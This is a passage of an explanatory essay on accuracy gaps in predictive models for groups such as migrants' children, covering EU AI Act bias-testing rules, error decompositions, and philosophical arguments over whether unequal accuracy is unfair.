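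The AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to regulating accuracy gaps. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, which could include some forms of job-seeker profiling. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases. They must also document how accurate the system is for the specific groups on which it will be used, but they don't have to make it equally accurate for all of them.

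The Act also lets these developers use ethnic data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, not share them with other organisations, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The original exception is for developers, so an agency that buys a finished model may not be able to use the exception for its own audit. Holstege and colleagues also note that it is still unclear how the exception fits with the GDPR.

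The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment and public benefits, so the original date is no longer a safe basis for planning an audit. The Commission also proposed extending the exception for bias testing to other AI systems and to organisations that use them.

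A system like DUO's might fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Holstege and colleagues, though, list the Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling. If the Act doesn't apply, neither does its exception for bias testing, so an agency with a simple points system could find it harder to test for ethnic bias legally than one with a neural network.

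### Measuring a gap without holding ethnic data

Measuring an accuracy gap by migration background requires linking each person's score, outcome and background. DUO had scores for its students, outcomes for a small and selected group, and no individual data on background. An employment service is better placed because it eventually sees how long most people stay unemployed. But acting on the scores changes the outcomes. A flagged job seeker who finds work because of extra support looks like a false alarm. If the support works better for Germans than for migrants, the model will appear to make more false alarms about Germans.

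Agencies also have reasons to avoid collecting data on origin. Utrecht University's *Benefits of discriminatory algorithms unproven, drawbacks are clear* describes research by Gerwin van Schie on Dutch authorities that used migration background to estimate risks of crime and fraud. Van Schie found no evidence that this had made policy more effective, and argues that once officials record people's origin, someone will eventually use it to stigmatise them. The Amsterdam police removed the ethnic distinction from their crime forecasts in 2017. Removing it from the model makes sense, but if the police keep no separate record of residents' origin, they can't check whether the forecasts still treat neighbourhoods differently because of who lives there.

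A national statistical office could do the linking instead. The agency would send it scores and outcomes, and the office would add migration background and return only four numbers for each group: how many people the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, missed and cleared correctly. These are enough to calculate every error rate at a given cutoff. The Dutch office already rounds such totals to the nearest ten and withholds groups of fewer than ten people, which would hide some small groups with rare outcomes but still allow a national comparison. The agency would never hold anyone's ethnic data, but it would still need random checks to learn the outcomes for people its model didn't flag.

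## Why models predict some groups better than others

The remedy for an accuracy gap depends on its cause. If a model was trained on too few children of immigrants, more data on them will help. If the registers don't record their parents' schooling, someone has to collect that information. If they more often go through unforeseeable layoffs and family crises, a better algorithm won't close the gap. The measured gap can be the same in all three cases, so researchers have to split the error into parts and test where each comes from.

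### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, start with people whose records are identical. A model has to give them all the same prediction. Suppose 200 pupils have the same record and an average grade of 2.8, the model predicts 3.0 for each, and one of them gets 2.0. The prediction is 1.0 too high. Of this, 0.2 arises because the model has the average wrong, and 0.8 because the pupil is below that average. Over the whole population, the squares of these two parts add up:

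$$\text{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\text{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\text{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\text{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is everything in a person's record and $\hat f(X)$ is the prediction. *Irreducible error* is how much outcomes vary among people with the same record. *Learning error* is how far the model's predictions are from the true average outcomes for those people. More training cases or a better algorithm can reduce learning error, but only new predictors can reduce irreducible error.

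The follow-up interviews with 40 Fragile Families households were part of the same study. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately chose many children whose grades at 15 were far from what the best model in the Challenge predicted. The main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's grades or the prediction.

One of the children, whom the researchers call Bella, had a happy childhood and married parents with steady jobs. The last survey used for the predictions took place when she was 9, so it could not have recorded what happened afterwards. Her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

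Lola's grade average was 3.75, higher than the 3.04 the model predicted. When she was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. The survey had no measure of such helpers, though it could have included one.

In the interviews, what mattered differed from child to child, and no short list of questions emerged that would have fixed the predictions. Recording everything that mattered would take even more variables than the study already had, which would make it harder for a model to learn from the data. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 variables and an interaction between every pair has 500,500 quantities to estimate, while the Challenge had 2,121 training families.

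This conflict is greater for small groups. Adding the country where parents earned their qualifications could reduce irreducible error for children of immigrants. But if the training data include only 30 children for some of those countries, learning error for these children could rise by more than irreducible error falls.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups in a similar way. Their *noise* is irreducible error, and they divide learning error into two parts. Imagine training the same algorithm many times, each time on a new sample of people. *Bias* is the error that remains in the average of all these predictions, because the model has the wrong form. *Variance* is the error that arises because the predictions change from one sample to the next. For group $a$, the expected error is

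$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

$$\text{gap} = \big| (N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1) \big|$$

In the invented example below, a model predicts adults' income ranks, which run from 0 to 100. The first four rows are in squared ranks, and the typical error is the square root of the total.

| | Native-born parents | Immigrant parents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
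| Noise | 600 | 640 | 40 |
| Bias | 5 | 31 | 26 |
| Variance | 20 | 113 | 93 |
| Total squared error | 625 | 784 | 159 |
| Typical error | 25 ranks | 28 ranks | 3 ranks |

With unlimited training data, the variance would disappear and the gap in typical error would shrink from 3 ranks to 1.3. A model of the right form would also remove the bias, leaving a gap of 0.8 ranks. Only better information about the children of immigrants could close the remaining gap without making predictions worse for the other group. Chen and colleagues prove the general result that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal errors only with additional information or with some avoidable error.

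The differences can also cancel out. If noise were 119 points higher for people with native-born parents, the two groups would have the same total error, even though the model still fitted the children of immigrants badly. Equal accuracy therefore does not prove that the model is as good as it could be for both groups.

The formula also holds for yes-or-no predictions, but there variance can reduce errors for the kinds of people a model usually gets wrong, because an unstable model is sometimes right by chance.

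In real data, researchers can estimate variance by retraining a model on repeated samples. Noise and bias are much harder to separate when records contain many variables. But noise is the same for every model that uses the same predictors, so if two such models differ in error on the same group, the difference comes from bias or variance.

### Too few training cases

A small group can have high variance because the model has few similar people to learn from. To test for this, Chen and colleagues fit a separate learning curve for each group:

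$$\text{error}_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of training cases from the group, $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_a$ describe how fast error falls, and $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose a model makes errors for 21 percent of people in a majority with 100,000 training cases and for 30 percent of people in a minority with 1,000. If both groups have the same curve, with $\alpha = 3.16$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.20$, the whole gap comes from the difference in the number of training cases. With 4,000 training cases, the minority's error would fall to 25 percent. If it instead stayed close to 30 percent, a shortage of training cases would not explain the gap.

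A researcher who can't find 3,000 more members of the minority can still test whether sample size explains the gap, by training a model on fewer members of the majority. In the example, if sample size is the cause, a model trained on only 1,000 members of the majority would also make errors for 30 percent of them. If it still made errors for only about 21 percent, the minority's higher error rate would have another cause.

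Chen and colleagues fitted curves of error against training sample size for a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The model missed 45 percent of high-earning women and 39 percent of high-earning men. This gap had shrunk by 40 percent as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the curves suggest it would be about 4 points with unlimited data. The false positive rate was 11 percent for men and 3 percent for women, and the curves suggest that even unlimited data would not change this 8-point gap.

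In another test, a model predicted the star ratings of book reviews from their text. Its squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimate that adding enough reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate this gap.

The smallest group isn't always the hardest to predict. In one study that predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3 percent of the total, compared with 71 percent for White patients. In lending, too, a shortage of cases is unlikely to explain why predictions are less accurate for minority applicants, because Blattner and Nelson's training data contained roughly 84,000 of them.

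The Dutch PreFer learning curves can't settle the question for migrants, because they cover the whole population.

### Missing and short records

A dataset can include many people from a group but little information about each of them. National registers usually record qualifications earned in the country, but often not those that immigrants earned before they arrived. *Double Disadvantage in a Nordic Welfare State*, a study of parents' employment in Finland between 1987 and 2018, excluded everyone born abroad because the data on their education were often deficient. The registers may contain complete school records for these immigrants' Finnish-born children but nothing about the parents' schooling.

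Researchers often handle missing information by adding a marker for it, as Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues did for parents' education. The marker keeps these people in the data and lets the model predict the right average for them. But it puts the children of a surgeon trained in Damascus in the same category as the children of a farmer who left school at 12, so the model cannot use the difference in their parents' education to predict their outcomes.

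Short records have a similar effect. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues use each child's neighbourhood from a single year, 2010, and point out that the same entry can stand for a stable childhood home or a recent move. This matters more for families who have just arrived in the Netherlands, because Dutch registers don't include their earlier addresses and schools.

The most direct test, as with the longevity data, is to add the missing facts and see whether the gap narrows. Here, a researcher could ask a sample of immigrant parents about their schooling and jobs abroad.

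An easier test is to delete parents' education from the records of children of natives until it is missing as often as it is for children of immigrants, then retrain the model. If accuracy for children of natives falls to the level for children of immigrants, missing data are enough to explain the gap. The test is imperfect because education isn't missing at random in real records. The parents whose education wasn't recorded may also be the ones whose children's outcomes are hardest to predict.

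Before paying for new data, researchers can check where the errors are concentrated. In the census data, Chen and colleagues found that the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women in managerial jobs, compared with 16 percent of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54 percent of high-earning women and 46 percent of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since being a manager seems to predict a man's salary better than a woman's.

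Lending is the only case in which researchers have measured how much of the gap in accuracy between groups is associated with the type of record. Differences in applicants' credit files, including files with little credit history, accounted for about half of that gap.

### When the same facts mean different things

A father's university degree can predict different outcomes for children of natives and children of immigrants. A native father with a degree might work as an engineer, while an immigrant father whose degree employers don't recognise might drive a taxi but still help with homework and expect his children to go to university. A model trained mostly on children of natives will learn how a father's degree relates to outcomes in native families and apply that to immigrant families. The resulting error is bias, and more training data from the same mix of families won't remove it unless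 the model can treat the groups differently.

Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues cite a theory from migration research that children of migrants do better at school when they live near highly educated migrants, who can support them and act as role models. A model that includes only the average education of all neighbours would miss this effect. A researcher could add the share of highly educated migrants among the neighbours, or use a model that can find the pattern in the links between people.

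The usual test compares one pooled model with a separate model for each group. If the separate models predict the minority much better, the relationships between the predictors and the outcome probably differ between groups. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because each separate model is trained on fewer people.

Splitting the data by group increases variance because each model is trained on fewer cases. In a linear regression, variance is roughly the noise times the number of predictors, divided by the number of training cases. With 50 predictors, 10,000 people and noise of 600, variance is about 3. A separate model for the 1,000 people in the minority would have a variance of about 30, so splitting would improve predictions for them only if the pooled model's bias for them was larger than about 27. In early tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate models increased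 the error for both groups, so they used one model for everyone.

A pooled model that includes group membership and lets the effects of a few important predictors differ between groups avoids much of this drawback. If this model predicts better, the researcher still has to find out why. Adding data on where the father earned his degree and whether he works in his field would show whether the two degrees differ. If the gap remains, the same kind of degree may lead to different outcomes in the two groups, perhaps because of discrimination.

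The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from the American school model that Li and colleagues applied in 65 countries. The model predicted worse in less developed countries, but models trained on each country's own pupils did not. In US mortgage lending, however, separate models for minority applicants made no difference.

The Danish evidence is only weak support for the view that adding group membership would not make the models more accurate. Nielsen and colleagues take it as a sign of this that natives and immigrants with the same predicted chance graduate at similar rates. But a model can pass this test and still make wrong predictions from one group's records. Suppose it predicts a 70 percent chance for two equally common kinds of immigrant students, but 60 percent of one kind and 80 percent of the other graduate. Their average graduation rate is 70 percent, as predicted, so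 the test does not detect the errors.

Some models can't represent differences between groups well even when they contain the right variables. *Comparing Surface and Linear Estimates of the Black White Hazard Gap* (2026) raises the concern that the usual regression for mortality may misestimate the extra risk of death for Black Americans when deaths are rare, the sample is unbalanced and risk factors depend on one another. The study compares such a regression with a neural network on data from 15,259 older Americans. It is about estimating a group's risk, though, and a model could get this wrong without ranking individuals any worse.

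### Errors in the outcome

All the explanations so far assume that the researcher knows what really happened to people. If the outcome is wrong more often for one group, the model will seem less accurate for that group even if its predictions are equally good. Suppose a model is right about 85 percent of people in both groups, but the register has the wrong employment status for 10 percent of immigrants, at random. The measured accuracy for immigrants will be 78 percent:

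$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

The formula for bias, variance and noise counts random recording errors as noise, so a researcher could easily mistake them for real uncertainty in people's lives. Chen and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover errors in the outcome data.

Data errors that aren't random can make a model look more accurate than it is. If the police record a larger share of offences in certain neighbourhoods, a model that uses people's addresses will predict recorded offences well there, even if it doesn't predict actual offences well.

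Outcome data are often missing for people who emigrate. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues excluded 1,272 people who had been out of the Netherlands for more than a year and 4,734 whose education data were missing, for example because they had died. Together they made up only 3 percent of the cohort, too few to affect the overall results much. The share could be considerably higher among children of immigrants, some of whom move to their parents' country or to a third one.

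A researcher who can't trace the people who emigrated can still calculate the range of possible accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children of immigrants and 10 of 1,000 children of natives have emigrated, and the model is right about 80 percent of those who stayed in each group. Its accuracy for all the children of immigrants is then between 72 and 82 percent, depending on how many of the emigrants it predicted correctly. For the children of natives, the range is 79 to 80 percent. The measured gap would be zero, but the true gap could be 8 points.

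To test whether errors in the recorded outcomes contribute to the accuracy gap, researchers would correct the outcomes for a sample of people, using interviews or records from other countries, and score the same predictions again. If the gap shrinks, those errors were part of the cause. Researchers should then retrain the model on corrected outcomes, because it may have learned from the same errors.

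### Shocks and real variation

Some groups may be harder to predict because their lives are disrupted more often. A parent can die in any family, but temporary jobs, evictions and serious illness are more common among poor people. The same event can also do more harm to a family without savings or relatives nearby. In both cases, people whose records look identical at 18 will differ more by 30 than their counterparts in other groups.

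Interviews with 40 Fragile Families households show how such events make predictions wrong. They do not show whether these events explain gaps between groups, because Lundberg and colleagues chose the families to learn about large errors, not to compare how often such errors occurred in each group.

When more data and better algorithms fail to close the gap in accuracy between groups, researchers tend to attribute it to real variation in outcomes. That is risky, because missing predictors and random errors in the outcome can produce the same gap. Register data allow a more direct test. A researcher can add events to the model that happened after the date of the prediction, such as a parent's death, a layoff or a divorce. The result is no longer a forecast, but if the gap closes, later events were probably responsible.

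Another way to test whether shocks explain the accuracy gap between groups is to shorten the time between prediction and outcome, which leaves less time for shocks. If the gap is small for predictions one year ahead and large for predictions ten years ahead, shocks are a plausible cause. But the one-year gap may also be small because a recent job or school mark makes up for missing information about the family.

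A different check, averaging an outcome over several periods, can show how much of the error comes from short-lived disturbances. Charles, a boy in the interviews, had a grade average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 because he spent one term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it, so averaging them over several terms would have removed most of this error. The same check works for gaps in accuracy between groups, for example by averaging yearly incomes.

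The Dutch children without a registered father may illustrate two causes, bias and noise. More flexible models improved predictions for the girls but not much for the boys. The simpler model therefore seems to have missed patterns in the girls' data, which is bias. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues suggest that boys' results may depend more on things the registers don't contain, such as parenting and community support, whose effects would be noise.

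### Base rates

Differences in base rates can produce a gap in predictive performance even when the data and the model are sound, and measures meant to correct for these differences do so only partly. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* argues that they make $R^2$ values hard to compare across outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, where 23 percent of caregivers in the training data had taken part in job training but only 6 percent of families had been evicted.

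Suppose the odds of an event are twice as high for half the people in a group as for the other half, and the model correctly identifies which half each person belongs to.

| | Event happens to 23% | Event happens to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the higher-risk half | 29% | 7.9% |
| Risk in the lower-risk half | 17% | 4.1% |
| $R^2$ | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The $R^2$ is three times as high in the first column, although the model separates the two halves equally well. If the columns were two social groups, a researcher would find a large gap between them using $R^2$ but none using the AUC.

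Researchers can test whether different base rates explain the gap by sampling each group so that the outcome is equally common in every sample, then evaluating the model again. If the gap disappears, the difference in base rates probably caused it. If the gap remains, as it might when the base rates were already similar, there must be another cause. In the intensive-care data, 10.3 percent of Hispanic patients and 10.9 percent of Black patients died in hospital, yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

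### Comparing the cases

The table lists the main accuracy gaps from the earlier sections. "Worse" means the model predicted less accurately for the group in the first column than for the comparison group.

| Group and study | Outcome | Measure | Direction | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority and low-income mortgage applicants, US (Blattner and Nelson) | Falling 90 days behind on a debt | AUC | Worse | Less informative credit files, for about half the gap |
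| Children of less educated parents, Finland (Kuikka) | Early employment and unemployment | Overall accuracy, accuracy for unemployment | Worse overall, slightly better for unemployment | Not tested; base rates could explain both results |
| Children without a registered father, Netherlands (Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues) | Completing a degree | MCC | Worse | Too simple a model, for part of the gap |
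| Children of less educated mothers, Canary Islands (Marrero and colleagues) | Bottom or top quarter in mathematics | Recall | Better for the bottom, worse for the top | Not tested; base rates are likely |
| Immigrants and students with low-status parents, Denmark (Nielsen and colleagues) | Finishing a degree programme | ABROCA | Not shown by the measure | Not tested |
| Immigrants and their children, Germany (Jaime and Kern) | Unemployment, high income | Balanced accuracy | Worse | Not tested |
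| Migrants, Flanders (Desiere and Struyven) | Long-term unemployment | False positive rate | Worse | Not tested |
| Non-White pupils, Wisconsin (Perdomo and colleagues) | Graduating on time | Accuracy of risk scores | Better | Not tested |
| Black and less educated people over 50, US (Badolato and colleagues) | Survival | AUC, Brier score | Worse | Real variation is plausible; the choice of algorithm is unlikely |
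| Black, poor and less educated men born in 1910, US (Breen and Seltzer) | Age at death | $R^2$ | Worse | Real variation or poor records |
| Pupils in less developed countries, American model (Li and colleagues) | Top tenth in science | Balanced accuracy | Worse | Relationships that differ between countries |

Most of the gaps disadvantage the group that is already worse off. This is fairly consistent for measures of how well a model ranks people or explains differences within a group, such as the AUC and $R^2$, although Wisconsin is an unexplained exception. Recall, however, tends to be higher for disadvantaged groups when the model predicts unemployment or low marks, and lower when it predicts success, because a group's base rate affects how many of its members cross the threshold.

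Findings are mixed on whether a better algorithm narrows the gap between groups. For Dutch children without a registered father, switching from logistic regression to the network model reduced the gap by more than a third. In American studies of lending and longevity, better or different algorithms left most of the gap in place. The results may differ because a simple model depends most on the father's income and education, which are missing for these Dutch children, while the network model can use data on relatives, classmates and neighbours instead. Lenders have no similar substitute for the information missing from a thin credit file.

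Differences in setting explain some of the apparent conflict between the results on pooled models. The American school model failed in countries with different schools, incomes and expectations. Minority borrowers in the United States deal with the same banks and the same kinds of loans as everyone else, so a missed payment probably means much the same for them as for other borrowers. Immigrants and their children could be closer to either case, depending on how recently the family arrived and whether the predictors describe life before or after the move.

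Almost none of the possible causes has been tested for migration background. The German and Flemish studies found that models predicted worse for migrants, but did not establish why. None of the studies in the table seems to report a learning curve for migrants or their children, add parents' foreign schooling to a model, or correct the outcomes of people who emigrated. The last two would require new data, but a researcher with access to the Dutch or Swedish registers could already test the effect of sample size by training a model on a sample of natives as small as the migrant group and checking how much of the gap was left.

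## Whether unequal accuracy is unfair

Lenders, universities and employment offices usually have to decide what to do about an accuracy gap before anyone has found its cause. One view is that they owe people equally accurate judgements, whatever their group. The fairness criterion based on this view, *equal accuracy*, requires a model to be right about the same share of people in each group. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), by the philosopher Brian Hedden, examines eleven statistical criteria, including this one. Much of this debate began with arguments about race and crime in the United States, but most of the reasoning applies to any two groups.

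### Reasons to want equal accuracy

People whom a model predicts badly bear a risk that others don't. In the earlier lending example, groups A and B were equally good borrowers on average, but the score was noisier in group B. With a high cutoff, the lender accepted 64 percent of the best applicants in group A but only 23 percent of the best in group B. This is unfair under a principle that Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose: a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes don't have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm.

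The same mistake can also harm disadvantaged people more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Robert Long's argument that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors in each group. Bail set too high, for example, is a heavier burden for people with less money. The entry also describes what the philosopher David Grant calls evidentiary unfairness: disadvantaged people have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood has trouble showing it.

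Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) that a model's poor performance for a disadvantaged group can be unjust in itself, regardless of how anyone uses the model to make decisions. Researchers and engineers tend to treat the experience of better-off people as normal, in everything from camera sensors to the census. Their models then work worse for everyone else, which helps sustain the inequality.

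### Making predictions worse

A strict rule of equal accuracy has the absurd implication that a model can be made fairer just by making its predictions worse for one group. In the unemployment example at the start, the model was right about 87 percent of people with native-born parents and 81 percent of people with immigrant parents. An agency could equalise these figures by reversing about 8 percent of its predictions for the first group, chosen at random. About 60 more people in every 1,000 in that group would then get a wrong prediction, and the predictions for children of immigrants would not improve.

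Lazar and Stone word their principle to avoid this. They call a model just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups "without a disproportionate decline" in its performance for advantaged ones. Making predictions worse for natives doesn't help meet that condition. But the principle doesn't define "disproportionate". If a change to the model gave correct predictions to 50 more people in a minority but wrong ones to 100 more people in a much larger majority, supporters of the principle could disagree about whether to make it.

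Closing a gap between groups can increase inequality within them. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) applied economists' indices of income inequality to the benefits people get from an algorithm's decisions. These indices split total inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. Existing fairness methods removed the inequality between groups, which was sometimes only a small fraction of the total, but could increase inequality within groups so much that overall inequality rose.

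Different base rates can also make accuracy unequal. In the unemployment example, the model has the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, so the whole 6-point gap comes from the difference in their unemployment rates. Lazar and Stone accept that a gap is less unjust if it has an innocent statistical cause and more unjust if it is rooted in past injustice. The two kinds of cause can be hard to tell apart. If employers turn down qualified applicants because of their parents' origin, the higher unemployment rate is partly the result of injustice.

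### Equal accuracy with opposite errors

A model can be equally accurate for two groups even if its mistakes favor one and disadvantage the other, because overall accuracy counts every mistake the same. Grazioso et al. (2026) warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that checking accuracy alone can therefore hide serious prejudice. The invented exam results in legal scholar Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) illustrate this. In her example, an A is the right grade for a prepared student and a C is the right grade for an unprepared one.

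| | 100 women | 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, got an A | 60 | 16 |
| Prepared, got a C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, got an A | 20 | 5 |
| Unprepared, got a C | 14 | 57 |
| Correct grades | 74% | 73% |
| Prepared students who got a C | 9% | 58% |

The exam is almost equally accurate for women and men, and an A is about equally reliable for both. But most prepared men get a C, and most unprepared women get an A. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues more generally that equal accuracy is hard to measure and wouldn't be enough for equal justice.

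The best-known real case is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was wrong about Black and white defendants roughly equally often, but in different ways. Among people who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, and both organisations' figures were correct.

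### The impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. Take a group with base rate $p$. The share of the group that the model flags correctly is $p(1-\text{FNR})$, where FNR is the false negative rate. If a share PPV of all flags is correct (the precision), there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false alarms for each correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the share of people without the outcome, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

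$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If precision and the false negative rate are the same in two groups but $p$ differs, the false positive rate has to differ too. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of the people a model flagged reoffended, and the model missed 40 percent of reoffenders. Its false positive rate would then be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

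Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for predicted probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, and for the same average score in both groups among people with the outcome ($s_1$) and among people without it ($s_0$). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$ must hold for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

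$$p_a - p_b = (p_a - p_b)(s_1 - s_0)$$

A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or $s_1 - s_0 = 1$. The second case is perfect prediction, in which everyone with the outcome gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. The same limit applies to a caseworker's or a judge's estimates.

Neither theorem rules out equal accuracy. Suppose everyone in one group has a 30 percent risk, while half of another group has a 30 percent risk and the other half 70 percent. A model that predicts these risks exactly and flags anyone above 50 percent is calibrated and correct for 70 percent of people in each group, though the base rates are 30 and 50 percent. The Brier scores are also equal, at 0.21. The theorems apply to the types of error, which do differ between the groups. The model misses everyone with the outcome in the first group and 30 percent of those with it in the second.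 It flags nobody in the first group, but wrongly flags 30 percent of people without the outcome in the second. An agency therefore can't excuse an accuracy gap by saying that these theorems make it unavoidable.

More accurate predictions also ease the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, considered any model whose probabilities are calibrated for the population as a whole. *Imbalance* is how much higher one group's scores are among people with the same outcome. *Miscalibration* is how much more often the outcome happens to that group among people with the same score. With weights for how much the groups overlap,

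$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE} \times (q_1 - q_0)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $q_1$ is the group's share of people with the outcome and $q_0$ is its share of people without it. In the unemployment example, children of immigrants are 75 percent of the unemployed and 44 percent of the others, a difference of 0.31. A model that gave everyone a 20 percent risk would have a mean squared error of 0.16, so the total would be 0.05. All of it would be miscalibration, because the true risks are 10 and 30 percent. Halving the error would halve the total.

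The total is a net figure, so unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out, and it doesn't include the accuracy gap itself. Still, Elzayn and Goldin's experiments are a further argument against making predictions worse for the sake of equality. Many fairness adjustments mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

An auditor also can't settle the matter by checking more criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of checks and still fail another one. This is a reason to distrust certificates of fairness, but it treats every difference between the groups as potentially unfair, an assumption Hedden rejects.

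### Coins and smudged labels

Hedden's argument uses coins with different chances of landing heads, each labelled with its exact chance. Everyone gets a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of heads | 12 people at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 people at 60%, 10 at 40% |
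| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The algorithm is wrong twice as often in room B, even though the base rates are equal. It uses the best possible evidence, doesn't consider which room someone is in and applies the same rules to everyone. Hedden concludes that nobody is treated unfairly for being in room B, so unequal accuracy can't be unfair in itself. The example rules out ten of the eleven criteria as requirements of fairness, leaving only calibration within groups. Hedden allows that a gap in accuracy may be evidence of unfairness and that people may use fair predictions unfairly.

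Lazar and Stone reply that the example leaves out what makes real gaps unjust, because nobody's life depends on the coins and the people in room B have no history of being mistreated. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises another reply, that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

The example is convincing for accuracy gaps that come from irreducible error when the information is equally good for both groups. Suppose instead that someone had smudged the labels in room B. The algorithm could give everyone there a 50 percent chance and still be calibrated, because half of them do get heads. But people in room B could reasonably complain that nobody had recorded their chances properly. This is closer to the position of immigrants' children whose parents' schooling is missing from a register. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness,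 so the two examples are compatible. Together they suggest that a gap is unfair when someone could have avoided it with reasonable effort.

Others doubt that calibration deserves special status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu argued in 2025 that a score calibrated for one pair of groups won't be calibrated for every other group their members belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. For example, a score could mean the same for natives and immigrants but not for engineers' children and cleaners' children. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that people don't usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and allows that correcting unequal false positive rates afterwards may be acceptable.

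### Who has the complaint

Hellman also doubts that lower accuracy alone is unfair to a group. An exam might measure women's knowledge more accurately than men's, and err about men only by grading them too high. Well-prepared men then can't stand out from weaker men with the same grade. But if employers see only the grade, well-prepared women can't stand out from those weaker men either, so well-prepared students of both sexes have the same complaint.

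Hellman's reply depends on employers not knowing which candidates are men. A lender who knows that scores are noisier for group B will discount a high score from that group, so only the best applicants in group B lose out. Names, addresses and short credit files often reveal group membership, so the reply is weaker for immigrants than for anonymous exam candidates.

Hellman thinks the ratio of false positives to false negatives is more informative than accuracy. It can show whether an institution worries more about wrongly punishing one group and more about wrongly sparing another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) similarly treat unequal ratios as initial evidence that an institution doesn't care equally about both groups. Hellman doesn't consider them proof, since different base rates also produce them, but they are a reason to check the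 data and ask whether the model is adding to an earlier injustice. A parole board that counts childhood abuse against prisoners may be predicting accurately, but it disadvantages them further because of a wrong that someone else did to them.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that seem morally different, although both track crime patterns and both burden demographic groups unequally. It argues that the prevailing theories of fairness can't fully explain this apparent difference. Such cases are a problem for any purely statistical test of fairness.

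### Separate models and separate cutoffs

A decision maker who can't get better information can still change how the predictions are made and used. Separate models help when the same fact predicts an outcome differently in different groups. Hellman's example is unstable housing, which might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. A model that includes race could then count unstable housing only for white defendants. The CCC report mentions a useful test for separate models, that no group should prefer another group's model. Separate models could fail this test if a small group's model were trained on too few cases.

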